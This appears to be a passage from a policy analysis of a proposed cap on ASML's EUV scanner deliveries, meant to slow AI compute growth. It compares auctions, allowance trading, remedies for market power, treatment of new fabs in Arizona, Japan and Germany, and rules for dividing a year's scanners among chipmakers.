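The carmakers adapted in ways that chipmakers might copy. Toyota's *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints* describes how the company promoted more profitable models, such as a redesigned Celica, and worked harder to sell trucks, which the limit did not cover. The limit did not cover cars built in the United States either, and Honda opened a plant in Ohio in 1982, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2007). A chipmaker would find it harder to escape a scanner cap by moving production, because it would still have to buy scanners from ASML,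 but it could easily switch to more profitable chips.

Quotas can raise the profits of the firms they restrict. Each carmaker gains if its rivals sell fewer cars but is tempted to sell more itself. A ministry removes that temptation by fixing everyone's share. Matsushita and Repeta explained this in 1982 but doubted that prices would rise enough to make up for the lost sales. A later assessment, *The Route to Japan's Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles*, concludes that the larger Japanese carmakers did earn windfall profits. *The cost of the voluntary export restraint of Japanese automobile exports* estimates that American consumers lost $8.9 billion between 1981 and 1984, while American carmakers gained only $403 million. Much of the difference presumably went to Japanese carmakers and their dealers, although some was a loss to people who went without the car they wanted.

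Japanese carmakers could collect this rent because they both held the quotas and set the prices. Under a scanner cap, chipmakers would hold the allowances but ASML would set the scanner price, which matters a great deal if governments want to auction the allowances.

### How an auction would work

The regulator could sell a 65-unit cap in 6,500 lots of one-hundredth of a unit. An NXE:3800E would need 100 lots and the faster NXE:3800F would need 113. Bidders would have to show that they had a suitable cleanroom, or would have one by the delivery date, which would keep out speculators. AI companies could not bid, but they could finance a chipmaker's bid by paying for chips in advance.

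Each bidder would submit a sealed list of how many units it wanted at each price. The regulator would add up the lists and find the price at which total demand equalled the cap. If the cap were 65 units, and bidders wanted 70 at €70 million each and 65 at €80 million, everyone would pay €80 million per unit and the auction would raise €5.2 billion. Winners would then buy their scanners from ASML as usual. A limit on each bidder's share, perhaps 55%, would stop one firm from buying nearly everything.

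With so few bidders, the price could end up too low. Suppose a chipmaker would take 20 units at €80 million each, but can lower the price to €70 million by asking for only 17. It saves €170 million on the units it still buys and gives up three that were worth only slightly more to it than they would have cost. Montero notes that such underbidding can push prices far below the competitive level even with many bidders. A reserve price, the lowest the regulator will accept, limits how far the price can fall. The regulator would have to announce beforehand whether it would cancel unsold units or offer them again.

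Montero has also designed an auction that removes the reason to underbid. Everyone first pays the same price, and the regulator then gives each winner a rebate, so that its final payment equals the value other bidders lost because it won. In a simulation with five polluters on Chile's Bio-Bio River, the auction cut the cost of reducing pollution from $11.7 million a year under a uniform standard to $3.8 million, not counting what the firms paid for permits. The rebates ranged from $38 to almost $578,000. A scanner auction would have about as many bidders, but the regulator would find it hard to explain to the public why the largest chipmaker was getting the largest rebate.

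ASML's pricing is a more serious threat to the revenue. Suppose the last buyer to get a scanner would pay €280 million for the machine and the allowance together. If ASML charges €200 million, the allowance sells for €80 million. If ASML raises its price to €280 million, it still sells 65 scanners, but the allowance is worth nothing.

Krishna (1989), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, analysed this problem for import quotas on goods from a single foreign seller. In one example, with two markets of equal size and demand that falls about 3% for each 1% rise in price, a licence is worth nothing unless the quota is below one-eighth of normal imports. This is true even though the seller loses some sales in the other market when it raises its price. A worldwide scanner cap would leave ASML no uncapped market in which to lose sales, so it would have even less reason to keep its price down.

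Krishna does not expect revenue to be exactly zero in practice, because licences have some value when demand is uncertain. ASML also currently seems to charge less than buyers would pay, and it agrees prices long before delivery. Early auctions could therefore raise a lot of money, but later ones might raise little.

In *Making Altruism Pay in Auction Quotas*, Krishna (1990) finds that giving the producer part of the auction revenue weakens its reason to raise prices. This would help less under a worldwide cap. If ASML received half of the revenue, it would still gain 50 cents for every euro it added to a scanner's price. An agreed limit on ASML's prices would protect the revenue better.

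Any remaining money could go to the Dutch government, to the states where the scanners stand, or to all parties by a formula. Money is much easier to divide than scanners. If five states divided it by GDP, as in the earlier example, China would get about a third of €5.2 billion, or about €1.7 billion a year, even if it received no EUV scanners.

### Which chips would win

An auction gives scanners to the firms that expect to earn the most from them. The usual argument for auctions is that this keeps the cap's cost to the economy as low as possible. But those firms are probably the ones making AI chips and high-bandwidth memory, and the cap is supposed to slow the growth of AI computing.

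Suppose half of the 85 scanners planned for 2027 would have served AI and half everything else. If a cap of 65 reduced both uses equally, each would get 32.5. If AI chipmakers outbid the others, they would keep all 42.5 of their scanners and the makers of phone, laptop and other chips would get the remaining 22.5, so the cap would not slow AI that year.

Memory makers could be especially strong bidders. In the earlier illustration, one scanner supports 80,000 logic wafers or 320,000 DRAM wafers a year. To justify paying €200 million to use it for a year, a logic maker would need €2,500 of extra profit per wafer, and a memory maker only €625.

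Free allowances would not solve this problem. A chipmaker that received them would still want to make its most profitable chips, much as Toyota promoted the Celica, and could also move its existing scanners from phone chips to AI chips. An auction makes this shift faster because it also moves scanners between firms. A direct limit on AI chips, like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would address the problem better than any rule about who gets the scanners.

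### Trading and its conditions

If firms can trade quotas, they can change the initial allocation. A foundry whose cleanroom is behind schedule could sell its quota for three scanners to SK Hynix, and the regulator would record the transfer before ASML delivered the machines.

In a competitive market with low trading costs, the final use of allowances does not depend on who received them first. A chipmaker would weigh using an allowance against selling it, as the European power companies did with their free carbon allowances. The first allocation then determines who profits from the allowances but not which fabs get scanners. Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this the independence property. Their 2011 review, *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, found support for it in some trading schemes but not in all.

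The market for scanner allowances would have about half a dozen buyers, and one of them, TSMC, has about half of the world's EUV scanners. Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market with one large firm that can influence the price and many small firms that cannot. The price stays at the competitive level only if the large firm's initial allocation equals what it would hold under competition. If it receives more, it sells too few allowances, which keeps the price high, and if it receives less, it buys too few, which keeps the price low.

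A numerical version shows how much this could matter. Suppose the next unit is worth 220 − 4q million euros to a large foundry that already has q units, and 200 − 4r million to the other chipmakers when they have r units between them. With 65 units and perfect competition, the foundry would always end up with 35 and the others with 30, at a price of €80 million. If the foundry takes its effect on the price into account, the results are:

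| Foundry's initial units | Trade | Price (€ million) | Foundry's final units | Others' final units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | buys 8 | 64 | 31 | 34 |
| 35 | none | 80 | 35 | 30 |
| 47 | sells 8 | 96 | 39 | 26 |

Under competition, the foundry would trade 12 units in the top and bottom rows, but here it trades only eight. Trading therefore corrects only two-thirds of a poor initial allocation in this example.

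The model assumes that the other firms don't try to influence the price, but Samsung and SK Hynix probably would. It also assumes that trading is easy. On the Fox River in Wisconsin, firms and towns could trade the right to discharge waste and apparently had much to gain from it, but Montero cites a record of only one trade. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits worked much better. Its four largest participants received 43% of the permits for 1995 to 1999, and studies found no sign that they manipulated the price. But that market also had many smaller participants, so the Fox River is a more useful guide to scanners.

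Letting firms save allowances for later years makes it more harmful to give a large firm too many. Montero describes a simulation in which firms could save permits. Costs were 7% higher than under competition when the large firm started with none of the saved stock, and 28% higher when it started with all of it. A large seller can release its permits slowly, but a large buyer has trouble holding the price down because others expect it to rise and wait to sell. If scanner allowances can be saved, it is safer to give the largest chipmaker slightly too few than slightly too many.

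### Buying scanners to keep them from a rival

Hahn's model leaves out competition in the chip market. A large foundry might also buy an allowance to keep it from a rival.

Suppose the foundry sells a million wafers a year. A rival with one more scanner could make 80,000 extra wafers and earn €1,000 on each, so a year's use of the scanner is worth €80 million to the rival. But the extra supply would lower wafer prices by €100, which would cost the foundry €100 million. The foundry would therefore pay more than the rival for the scanner, even if it never used it.

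In general, a firm gains from buying a scanner and leaving it idle when

price drop × its own wafers > rival's profit per wafer × rival's extra wafers

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the rival earned €2,000 per wafer, the scanner would be worth €160 million to it and it would win. The foundry would also have to outbid the rival for every later scanner. At today's high chip prices, leaving scanners idle would probably be too expensive. A weak or new competitor is in more danger because it earns little on each wafer at first.

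Krishna's *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations, The Snowball Effect Revisited* studies auctions in which the value of a licence or a scarce input depends on competition in a later market, and how they can lead to monopoly. Montero is less sure that large firms distort permit trading to hurt their rivals. In one of Montero's examples, other effects cancel out this distortion, so the large firm trades as many permits as it would if the product market were competitive, but permit and product prices are both higher. A regulator who looked only at the number of trades could therefore miss the problem.

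Montero's rebate auction would not prevent this either. It makes bidders reveal what an allowance is worth to them, but for the large foundry that value includes what it gains from harming its rival.

### Holding limits, deadlines, resale bans and separate pools

There are several ways to restrain a dominant buyer, and each has costs.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
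| Holding limit | One firm buying most of the allowances | Can keep scanners from the firm that would use them best |
| Use-it-or-lose-it rule | Hoarding and idle scanners | Penalises firms whose buildings are late |
| Ban on resale | Buying up allowances after the first allocation | Makes errors in the first allocation permanent |
| Separate pools for memory and logic | One kind of chipmaker outbidding the other | Leaves fewer bidders in each pool |

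A strict holding limit can cost more than the market power it is meant to prevent. In the numerical example, limiting the foundry to 40% of the cap, or 26 units, would shift nine units to firms that value them less, at a loss of €324 million. Market power costs only €64 million when the foundry starts with 47 units. These figures leave out the benefits of stronger competition among chipmakers, which could justify some loss. Even so, it seems better to set the limit slightly above what the largest firm is likely to need. The limit should also cover subsidiaries and joint ventures, or firms could use them to hold extra allowances.

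A use-it-or-lose-it rule is more precise. The regulator could take back an allowance if its owner had no scanner on order within a year, or if a delivered scanner was not printing wafers for sale within 18 months. This removes most of the foundry's reason to outbid a rival in the example above. If the foundry has to run the scanner, the extra wafers lower prices no matter who owns the scanner, so the foundry gains only its profit on those wafers. It could still run the machine slowly, but ASML services the scanners and would probably notice. Firms with genuine construction delays could use the limited carry-over described earlier.

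Banning resale would stop a large chipmaker from buying its rivals' allowances privately. It would also block another tactic Montero describes, in which a large firm stays out of the auction and then buys more cheaply from the winners. But a ban would leave a firm whose cleanroom is running late with allowances it could not use or sell. A better rule would let firms sell only through a public auction run by the regulator, where every chipmaker could bid and everyone could see the price.

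*Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023) suggests requiring firms to give competitors access to manufacturing equipment as another possible remedy for market power in the chip supply chain. This would be awkward for scanners already in a fab, because a chipmaker can't easily run its own process on a rival's production line. It would be simpler to make a dominant firm give up unused allowances before the scanners are delivered.

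Separate pools would divide the cap between memory and logic before any firm made a bid. If memory makers received 39%, their estimated share of ASML's system sales over 2024 to 2026, they would get about 25 of 65 units and logic makers would get 40. A boom in one kind of chip could not then take scanners from makers of the other. However, a foundry that buys 35 units would have 54% of the whole cap but 88% of the logic pool, so pools would make TSMC's dominance harder to manage. Because Samsung makes both kinds of chip, the scheme would also need a rule to stop it from moving scanners between pools.

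The separate pools for logic and memory would also do little to protect phones and laptops from AI demand, because all of these uses need both kinds of chip. AI accelerators need logic and high-bandwidth memory together, so a small memory pool might slow their production for a time. But memory makers could respond by converting ordinary DRAM lines to high-bandwidth memory, and phone makers would then be short of DRAM. Separate pools make sense mainly if governments want to guarantee some scanners to SK Hynix and Micron, or to Intel.

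## New fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany

A baseline counts past deliveries, so a fab still under construction earns its owner no allowances. The governments of the United States, Japan and Germany have all committed public money to such fabs, and would probably ask for scanners for any that needed them. TSMC could equip its new buildings in Arizona with allowances earned from its fabs in Taiwan, but Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, would get few allowances because it has received hardly any scanners. The main new fab in Germany will make older kinds of chip that do not need EUV.

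### Arizona

TSMC has five fabs in Phoenix, at different stages. The first has made 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, with yields close to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC has finished the building for the second, is installing equipment there, and expects volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to 张's transcript of its October 2026 earnings call, *台积电法说会*. TSMC is due to move equipment into the third fab in September 2027, and site preparation for the fourth had begun by July 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026 but has not announced a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

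Plans beyond these five are much less firm. In July TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) counts 12 fabs and packaging plants in the total. TSMC's website lists six logic fabs and two packaging plants under current plans and describes the rest as an intent. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said the schedule would depend on the market and put the number of extra plants at "probably" four or more, including packaging.

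The US government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants for its first three Arizona fabs, about a tenth of what TSMC then planned to spend on them.

Intel is the other chipmaker in Arizona that would compete for allowances. It began mass production there in October 2025 on its 18A process, which uses EUV, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, so it now owns part of one of the competitors.

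Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, is at a similar stage to TSMC's newer buildings. Samsung first planned it for 4-nanometre chips and may now use all of it for 2-nanometre ones. Industry estimates of its output have risen from 20,000 to as many as 50,000 wafers a month, but how much equipment Samsung installs will depend on the customers it wins, according to *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), a briefing by Japan's industry ministry, METI.

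### Japan

TSMC changed its plan for its second fab in Kumamoto, Japan. In October 2025 it planned to make 48,000 wafers a month on 6- and 12-nanometre processes, with first shipments in late 2027 and up to ¥732 billion in Japanese aid, according to METI's *半導体政策の動向* (2025). Wei told Japan's prime minister in February 2026 that the fab would make 3-nanometre chips, according to a reporter quoted in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026). Tseng reported that Taiwan's government approved the new plan in March, for 15,000 wafers a month.

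On 16 October 2026, Japan approved only 6,000 a month, starting in December 2028. According to Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026), this is a first phase, and the final capacity will depend on how much aid Japan provides. The other 9,000 of the 15,000 would therefore probably come from later phases that nobody has paid for yet.

Rapidus is building a 2-nanometre fab in Chitose, Hokkaido. It has made working prototype transistors and aims to start mass production in the fiscal year that begins in April 2027. Japan's support since 2022 will reach up to ¥2,454 billion, or roughly $16 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said early in 2026 that the company was talking to more than 60 potential customers and expected some to make announcements later that year. He also described the project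 as still in its early stages.

Micron makes DRAM in Hiroshima. METI's 2025 table specifies EUV for one project there, which produces 40,000 wafers a month of Micron's 1-gamma DRAM with up to ¥167 billion of aid. Another project of the same size, for the generation after 1-gamma, will almost certainly need EUV too. It should ship its first chips in mid-2028, and Japan will pay up to ¥500 billion of its cost of about ¥1.5 trillion.

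### Germany

Germany's largest new chip project is a joint venture in Dresden between TSMC, which owns 70%, and the European firms Bosch, Infineon and NXP. With €5 billion of German aid, it should make about 40,000 wafers a month on processes between 12 and 28 nanometres, none of which needs EUV. TSMC confirmed in July 2026 that the fab would serve carmakers and industrial customers. The new 3-nanometre fabs that TSMC listed in October were all in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan.

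Intel planned two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg with almost €10 billion of public money, which would have given Germany a much better claim to EUV scanners. It postponed them in 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025. No chipmaker seems to have announced a German fab that needs EUV since then.

Germany's claim is therefore to the option of using EUV scanners later. That option has some value, since TSMC switched a fab in Kumamoto to 3 nanometres while it was still under construction. If the EU held one quota for all its members, it could also use the EUV scanners Intel already runs in Ireland as a baseline.

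### How many scanners a fab needs

The number of scanners a fab needs is

scanners = (wafers per month × EUV exposures per wafer) / (wafers per hour × hours per month × share of time running)

Take the Kumamoto fab at 15,000 wafers a month, with the 20 EUV exposures per logic wafer assumed earlier. It needs 300,000 exposures a month. An NXE:3800E that exposes 230 wafers an hour and runs 80% of the time makes

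230 × 730 × 0.8 ≈ 134,000

exposures a month. The fab therefore needs 2.2 scanners, which means three.

That is a favourable case, because leading-edge processes often need a higher dose than the one in ASML's speed tests, some wafers have to go through twice, and scanners sometimes wait for wafers. In a more cautious case, where scanners reach half their rated speed and each wafer needs 25 exposures, the number needed rises to 5.6, or six whole scanners.

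| Fab | Wafers per month | Scanners, favourable case | Scanners, cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Kumamoto, first phase | 6,000 | 1 | 3 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, as Taiwan approved it | 15,000 | 3 | 6 |
| Samsung Taylor, lower estimate | 20,000 | 3 | 8 |
| Samsung Taylor, higher estimate | 50,000 | 8 | 19 |
| TSMC's whole Arizona site, if it reaches 100,000 | 100,000 | 15 | 38 |
| One Micron project in Hiroshima | 40,000 | 2 | 4 |

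The Micron row is based on five exposures per wafer in the favourable case and 25% more in the cautious case. The Arizona row uses the output that TSMC's term "Gigafab" implies for a cluster of fabs. The cautious column is probably more accurate for logic fabs. No fab would want to rely on a single scanner, because a breakdown would stop all its leading-edge production.

Even in the cautious case, a typical new fab needs fewer than ten scanners, a small part of a 65-unit cap. But TSMC alone had nearly 20 plants under construction worldwide in October 2026, some of them for packaging, so a rule that favoured all new fabs would soon use up the cap.

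### No special treatment

The simplest choice is to give new fabs no extra allowance. If firms hold the allowances, TSMC could manage without one. With 56% of a 65-scanner cap, it would receive about 36 scanners a year, and its second Arizona fab might need three to eight. TSMC can also add capacity without new deliveries, and is already converting equipment in Taiwan from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre production.

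TSMC might still choose to fill its Taiwanese fabs first. Its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, expects the new overseas fabs to reduce gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years. TSMC would therefore probably earn more from a scanner in Taiwan than from one in Arizona, although American customers and the US government would press it to equip Arizona anyway.

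Rapidus would do badly, because a firm would get only 0.17 units a year for each scanner in its baseline. A firm that began with two would wait almost three years for each new one, unless it could buy allowances.

National quotas would create the same difficulty for Japan as a whole. If Japan had five EUV scanners in the baseline and each new scanner counted against its host state's quota, Japan would receive less than one scanner a year. Equipping the Kumamoto fab for 15,000 wafers a month would then take all of Japan's quota for about four to seven years, even though the fab's owner, TSMC, is based in a state with ample quota.

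### A reserve for new entrants

A new-entrant reserve would set aside part of the cap for firms with few or no scanners. A 5% reserve under a 65-unit cap would contain 3.25 units a year. If Rapidus built a line for 20,000 wafers a month, the reserve could equip it in one to three years. TSMC would give up about 1.8 of its 36 units.

The EU's carbon market has used such reserves since 2005. In the early years each member state set its own, and together these came to about 3% of all allowances.

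Free emissions allowances for new plants influenced what companies built. Germany offered a new power station allowances for up to 750 kilograms of emissions per megawatt-hour if it burned coal, but only 365 if it burned gas. This gave companies an extra reason to build coal plants, even though the scheme was meant to cut emissions. A scanner reserve that gave each fab whatever it needed would similarly give more scanners to fabs whose processes used more EUV exposures. A fixed limit for each entrant, perhaps four scanners in its first few years, would avoid this.

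The size of a reserve is also hard to get right. For 2013 to 2020, the EU set aside 5% of all emissions allowances for new plants and clean-energy projects. Demand from new plants was weak after the financial crisis, and much of their share was still unclaimed when the period ended. Any unclaimed scanner allowances should go to the other buyers in the next year's allocation, since otherwise the reserve would lower the cap. At present the reserve seems more likely to be too small, because several firms could ask for the same 3.25 units.

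Governments would therefore have to define a new entrant narrowly. If the reserve were open to any new fab, TSMC could claim all of it for one building in Arizona. A better test is whether the firm that runs the fab has less than, say, 2% of the world's installed capacity (about eight scanners today), which would admit Rapidus but exclude TSMC.

The test should apply to whoever operates the fab or controls its output, because ownership can be misleading. TSMC has discussed using capacity at Musk's planned Terafab, and Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such fab. Terafab would formally be a new firm with no scanners, but if TSMC ran it, the reserved scanners would go to the largest incumbent.

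Intel and Micron are awkward cases because both use much less EUV than TSMC but are established chipmakers with other fabs. Including them would leave little for Rapidus. The choice of baseline or a separate pool would be a simpler way to help them.

### Moving allowances from older fabs

Allowances could also transfer with an owner from an old fab to a new one. The transfer is automatic if the firm holds the allowances, but it requires a rule if each fab or state has its own share.

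Germany had such a rule in the first phase of the carbon market. A company that replaced an old plant could transfer the old plant's allowances to the new one for four years. Without the rule, companies would have had a reason to keep old plants open, because most member states stopped giving allowances to a plant once it closed.

From 2013, EU rules halved a plant's free allowances if its output fell below half of its past level, and cut them further at lower thresholds. Some cement companies spread production across several plants to keep each one above the threshold and avoid losing allowances. The EU has since moved to smaller and more frequent adjustments.

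A closure rule could distort chipmaking in the same way. An old fab with 20 scanners in the baseline earns its owner about 3.4 units a year, worth about €270 million at the €80 million per unit used in the auction example. If closing the fab meant losing those units, the owner might keep it barely running to get new scanners for use elsewhere.

Attaching shares to firms removes this incentive. The regulator would need to cancel a share only if its holder stopped making EUV chips altogether, and it could then add the units to the reserve.

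Letting chipmakers move allowances freely between their fabs would solve most of TSMC's problem in Arizona and Kumamoto. Micron could use allowances from its Taiwanese fabs in Hiroshima, and Intel could use those from Oregon and Ireland in Arizona. Under national quotas, however, Taiwan would have to agree to give up part of its quota whenever TSMC or Micron moved allowances abroad. It might ask for something in return, or agree only to a yearly limit. Rapidus would gain nothing from free movement because it has no older fabs, and Dresden currently has no use for the allowances.

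### An exemption for fabs begun before a cut-off date

Governments could instead exempt scanners for fabs that were under way before a certain date, much as the Montreal Protocol made allowances for chemical plants that companies had already started or contracted for. Which fabs qualified would then depend on how governments defined "under way".

TSMC's Arizona site shows how much the definition matters. Suppose the cut-off is 31 December 2026 and each fab will make 20,000 wafers a month, which requires 2.98 to 7.4 scanners per fab.

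| Stage required by the cut-off | Arizona fabs that qualify | Exempt scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment installation has begun | Second | 3–8 |
| Site preparation has begun | Second to fifth | 12–30 |
| Owner has announced the fab | Up to nine | 27–67 |

The table omits the first fab because it is already in production. The bottom row includes the sixth fab in TSMC's current plans and assumes that all four extra plants are logic fabs, although some will do packaging. Even so, under the loosest definition, one company in one state could claim all the scanners allowed under a year's cap.

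An exemption would also help TSMC's other fabs. If the Arizona scanners did not count against TSMC's 36 units a year, the company could send all 36 to Taiwan. The world would get more scanners, so the cap would be weaker.

Deducting the exempt scanners from the owner's later allowances, as with honoured orders, would fix this, because the owner would get scanners earlier but no more of them in total. Rapidus could also get scanners early this way, but its future share would be too small ever to cover them, so it would still need the reserve.

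The exemption would not help the Dresden fab, whose current processes do not need EUV. If Germany persuaded a chipmaker to build an EUV fab after the cut-off, that fab would not qualify.

| Treatment | Arizona | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | TSMC and Intel use their own shares | Kumamoto depends on TSMC; Rapidus gets very little | No present effect |
| New-entrant reserve | Little, if large firms are excluded | Rapidus gains most | Could help a future newcomer |
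| Moving allowances | Helps TSMC and Intel | Helps Kumamoto and Hiroshima, but not Rapidus | Useful only if Dresden changes process |
| Cut-off exemption | Largest gain, especially under a loose definition | Helps all three sites if construction qualifies | No present effect |

Letting large firms move their allowances and keeping a small reserve for newcomers would meet most of the real need without adding scanners to the total. A short loan for fabs already installing equipment would also be reasonable in the cap's first year or two.

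### Idle cleanrooms and dependence on Taiwan

The first argument for helping new fabs is that a shortage of a few scanners could idle a much larger public investment. If Rapidus needed eight scanners at about €200 million each, they would cost €1.6 billion, while Japan has promised several times that in support. Without them, the cleanroom would have little use, and trained staff might leave.

This argument is strong for Rapidus but weak for TSMC, because TSMC can decide where to put about 36 scanners a year. If a subsidised cleanroom in Arizona stood empty, it would be because TSMC had chosen to use its scanners elsewhere. The American government could address that in its grant terms, without asking other countries for scanners.

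A cap has an effect only if some cleanrooms have to wait for scanners. Giving priority to subsidised cleanrooms would encourage governments to subsidise more of them to obtain more scanners. Japan's aid already influences the planned size of the Kumamoto fab, and under such a rule Japan could raise its share of the cap by paying for another phase.

The other main argument for new fabs is security of supply. A war, blockade or large earthquake in Taiwan could stop most of the world's advanced logic production, and a grandfathered cap would preserve this dependence.

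A reserve would hardly change Taiwan's share of scanners. Suppose Taiwan has half of today's 380 scanners and would otherwise receive half of each year's 65. If 5% of each year's supply were reserved and went entirely elsewhere, Taiwan's share would still be about 49% after five years. If TSMC also sent 12 scanners a year to Arizona and Japan instead of Taiwan, the share would fall to roughly 40%. Governments that care about concentration should therefore focus on where TSMC uses its own allowances.

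TSMC plans to move only partly in that direction. It intends to build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad. Fabs in Arizona would also do more to reduce the danger from an earthquake in Taiwan than to reduce the industry's dependence on one company.

A growing loophole is a more serious risk. In July 2026, TSMC announced four or more extra Arizona plants. It then sent a team to look at sites in Texas, and in December it began work on its fifth Arizona fab. It did all this for ordinary commercial reasons, with no scanner cap in prospect. If allowances were at stake, every large chipmaker would have a reason to announce more buildings, and host governments would gladly support the announcements.

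### Telling a real fab from an announcement

The fabs described above show which signs of progress are worth trusting.

Promised subsidies and headline investment totals are both weak evidence that a fab will be built. Germany had set aside nearly €10 billion for Intel's Magdeburg project, and Intel still cancelled it. By September 2026, Taiwan's government had approved $44 billion of TSMC's planned $265 billion for Arizona, or about a sixth, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). TSMC can apply for the rest later, so the gap does not suggest that the plan is false, but most of the plan is still open.

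The announced dates and sizes of fabs change even when the projects are genuine. TSMC (2022) scheduled 3-nanometre production in Arizona for 2026, but the company now expects it in the third quarter of 2027. The planned output of the Kumamoto fab fell from 48,000 wafers a month to 6,000 in its first phase, while its need for EUV rose. Plans for where to use a process can also change. TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC would keep production on its 1.4-nanometre process, A14, in Taiwan, but by December 2026 A14 was on the Arizona roadmap.

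A finished building is better evidence, but it doesn't establish how many scanners the owner will use, as Samsung's fab in Taylor shows. The most reliable signs are expensive and hard to reverse. They include a working cleanroom with enough power, paid orders for the etching and deposition machines used alongside scanners, and customers who have committed to buy the chips. ASML's staff have to prepare each site for installation, so they could confirm much of this.

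The regulator could release allowances in steps, as a project passes each test:

| What the owner can show | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Land, an announcement or a promised subsidy | Nothing |
| Foundations, a power contract and its own money spent | A place in the queue for the reserve or a loan |
| A cleanroom nearly ready, other machines ordered and customers signed | Allowances for the coming year, against a deposit |
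| Wafers for sale within 18 months of delivery | Its deposit back |

A deposit of 10% of each scanner's price, or about €20 million, would discourage firms from claiming scanners they might not use. A firm that missed the final deadline would lose the deposit and have to return an equal number of later allowances.

Japan already uses a version of this approach. The details of METI's support for Rapidus in 2027 and 2028 depend on strict monitoring of the company's technical progress and on how much private money it raises. Japan also requires the subsidised Kumamoto and Hiroshima projects to keep producing for at least ten years. A scanner regulator could use the same inspections, so the companies wouldn't have to provide most of the evidence twice.

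Under these tests, TSMC's second Arizona fab would probably qualify for a loan of scanners now, and its third in 2027. The fifth would receive nothing until TSMC had done much more than break ground. Rapidus has a working pilot line, so its case would depend mainly on whether the customers Koike expected have signed. The Kumamoto fab could join the queue for a loan, but only for the 6,000 wafers a month that Japan has approved.

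## One year's deliveries divided under five rules

The example below shows how much the choice of rule changes what each buyer gets. Six chipmakers order a total of 85 EUV scanners for one year, and the cap allows 48. The first number is ASML's planned low-NA output for 2027 and the second is its EUV sales in 2025, but the firms and their figures are invented. Every scanner is an NXE:3800E, so one scanner is one capacity unit.

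| Buyer | Scanners ordered | Share of installed base |
|---|---|---|
| A, a foundry | 32 | 55% |
| B, a maker of memory and logic | 18 | 20% |
| C, a memory maker | 16 | 10% |
| D, a memory maker | 8 | 5% |
| E, a logic maker | 7 | 10% |
| F, a new entrant | 4 | 0% |

C and E have equally large installed bases, but C has ordered more than twice as many scanners. C's share therefore depends heavily on whether the regulator divides the supply by orders or by installed base.

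### Three rules based on orders

Economists call this a claims problem: several parties have claims on something, and there is too little of it to satisfy them all. O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980; journal version 1982) gave an early formal treatment. In 1985 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler used the same approach to explain a puzzling division of an estate in the Talmud. Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014) surveys the large literature that has developed since. A valid division gives nobody a negative amount or more than they claimed, and uses up exactly what is available. Many divisions meet these conditions, so a rule is needed to choose one.

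The proportional rule fills the same fraction of every order:

scanners = order × 48/85

Each buyer gets about 56% of what it wanted.

The equal-awards rule gives every buyer the same number, except that nobody gets more than it ordered:

scanners = the smaller of the order and a

The regulator chooses a so that the total is 48. It can find a by handing out scanners evenly, with each buyer dropping out when its order is full. F drops out at 4, E at 7 and D at 8. Together they take 19, which leaves 29 for the other three, so a is 9.67.

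The equal-losses rule shares out the shortage instead:

scanners = order − b, or zero if b is larger than the order

The shortage is 37 scanners. Dividing it equally among the six buyers would cut each order by 6.17, but F ordered only four. F therefore gets nothing, and the other five orders are cut by the remaining 33 in total, so b is 6.6 scanners per buyer.

| Buyer | Ordered | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses |
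|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 18.1 | 9.67 | 25.4 |
| B | 18 | 10.2 | 9.67 | 11.4 |
| C | 16 | 9.0 | 9.67 | 9.4 |
| D | 8 | 4.5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| E | 7 | 4.0 | 7 | 0.4 |
| F | 4 | 2.3 | 4 | 0 |

Equal awards favour small buyers and equal losses favour large ones. C, in the middle, would hardly notice the difference.

Experiments give some indication of which of these rules people consider fair. Thomson describes one by Gächter and Riedl in which people leaned towards the proportional rule when claims were similar, but gave relatively more support to equal awards as claims diverged. In another, by Bosmans and Schokkaert, people chose divisions closer to proportional for investors in a bankrupt firm and closer to equal for pensioners. Chipmakers are much more like investors, so the proportional rule would probably be the easiest of the three to defend in public, even though A's order is eight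 times F's.

Aumann and Maschler's Talmud rule is a compromise that treats the first half of every claim by equal awards and the second half by equal losses. It would give A 21.5 scanners and everyone else half of their order. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) studies another kind of compromise, in which each claimant is guaranteed a minimum and the rest is divided in proportion to what each is still owed. With a minimum of four scanners, F would get its full order, E would get 5.2 and A would get 15.0. This would help a newcomer without anyone having to define a new entrant, but A would get three fewer scanners than under the plain proportional rule, and most of those would go to D, E and F.

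### Dividing by installed base

The fourth rule, grandfathering, multiplies the cap by each firm's share of existing scanners, regardless of how many it ordered. A gets 26.4 scanners, B 9.6, C 4.8, D 2.4, E 4.8 and F none.

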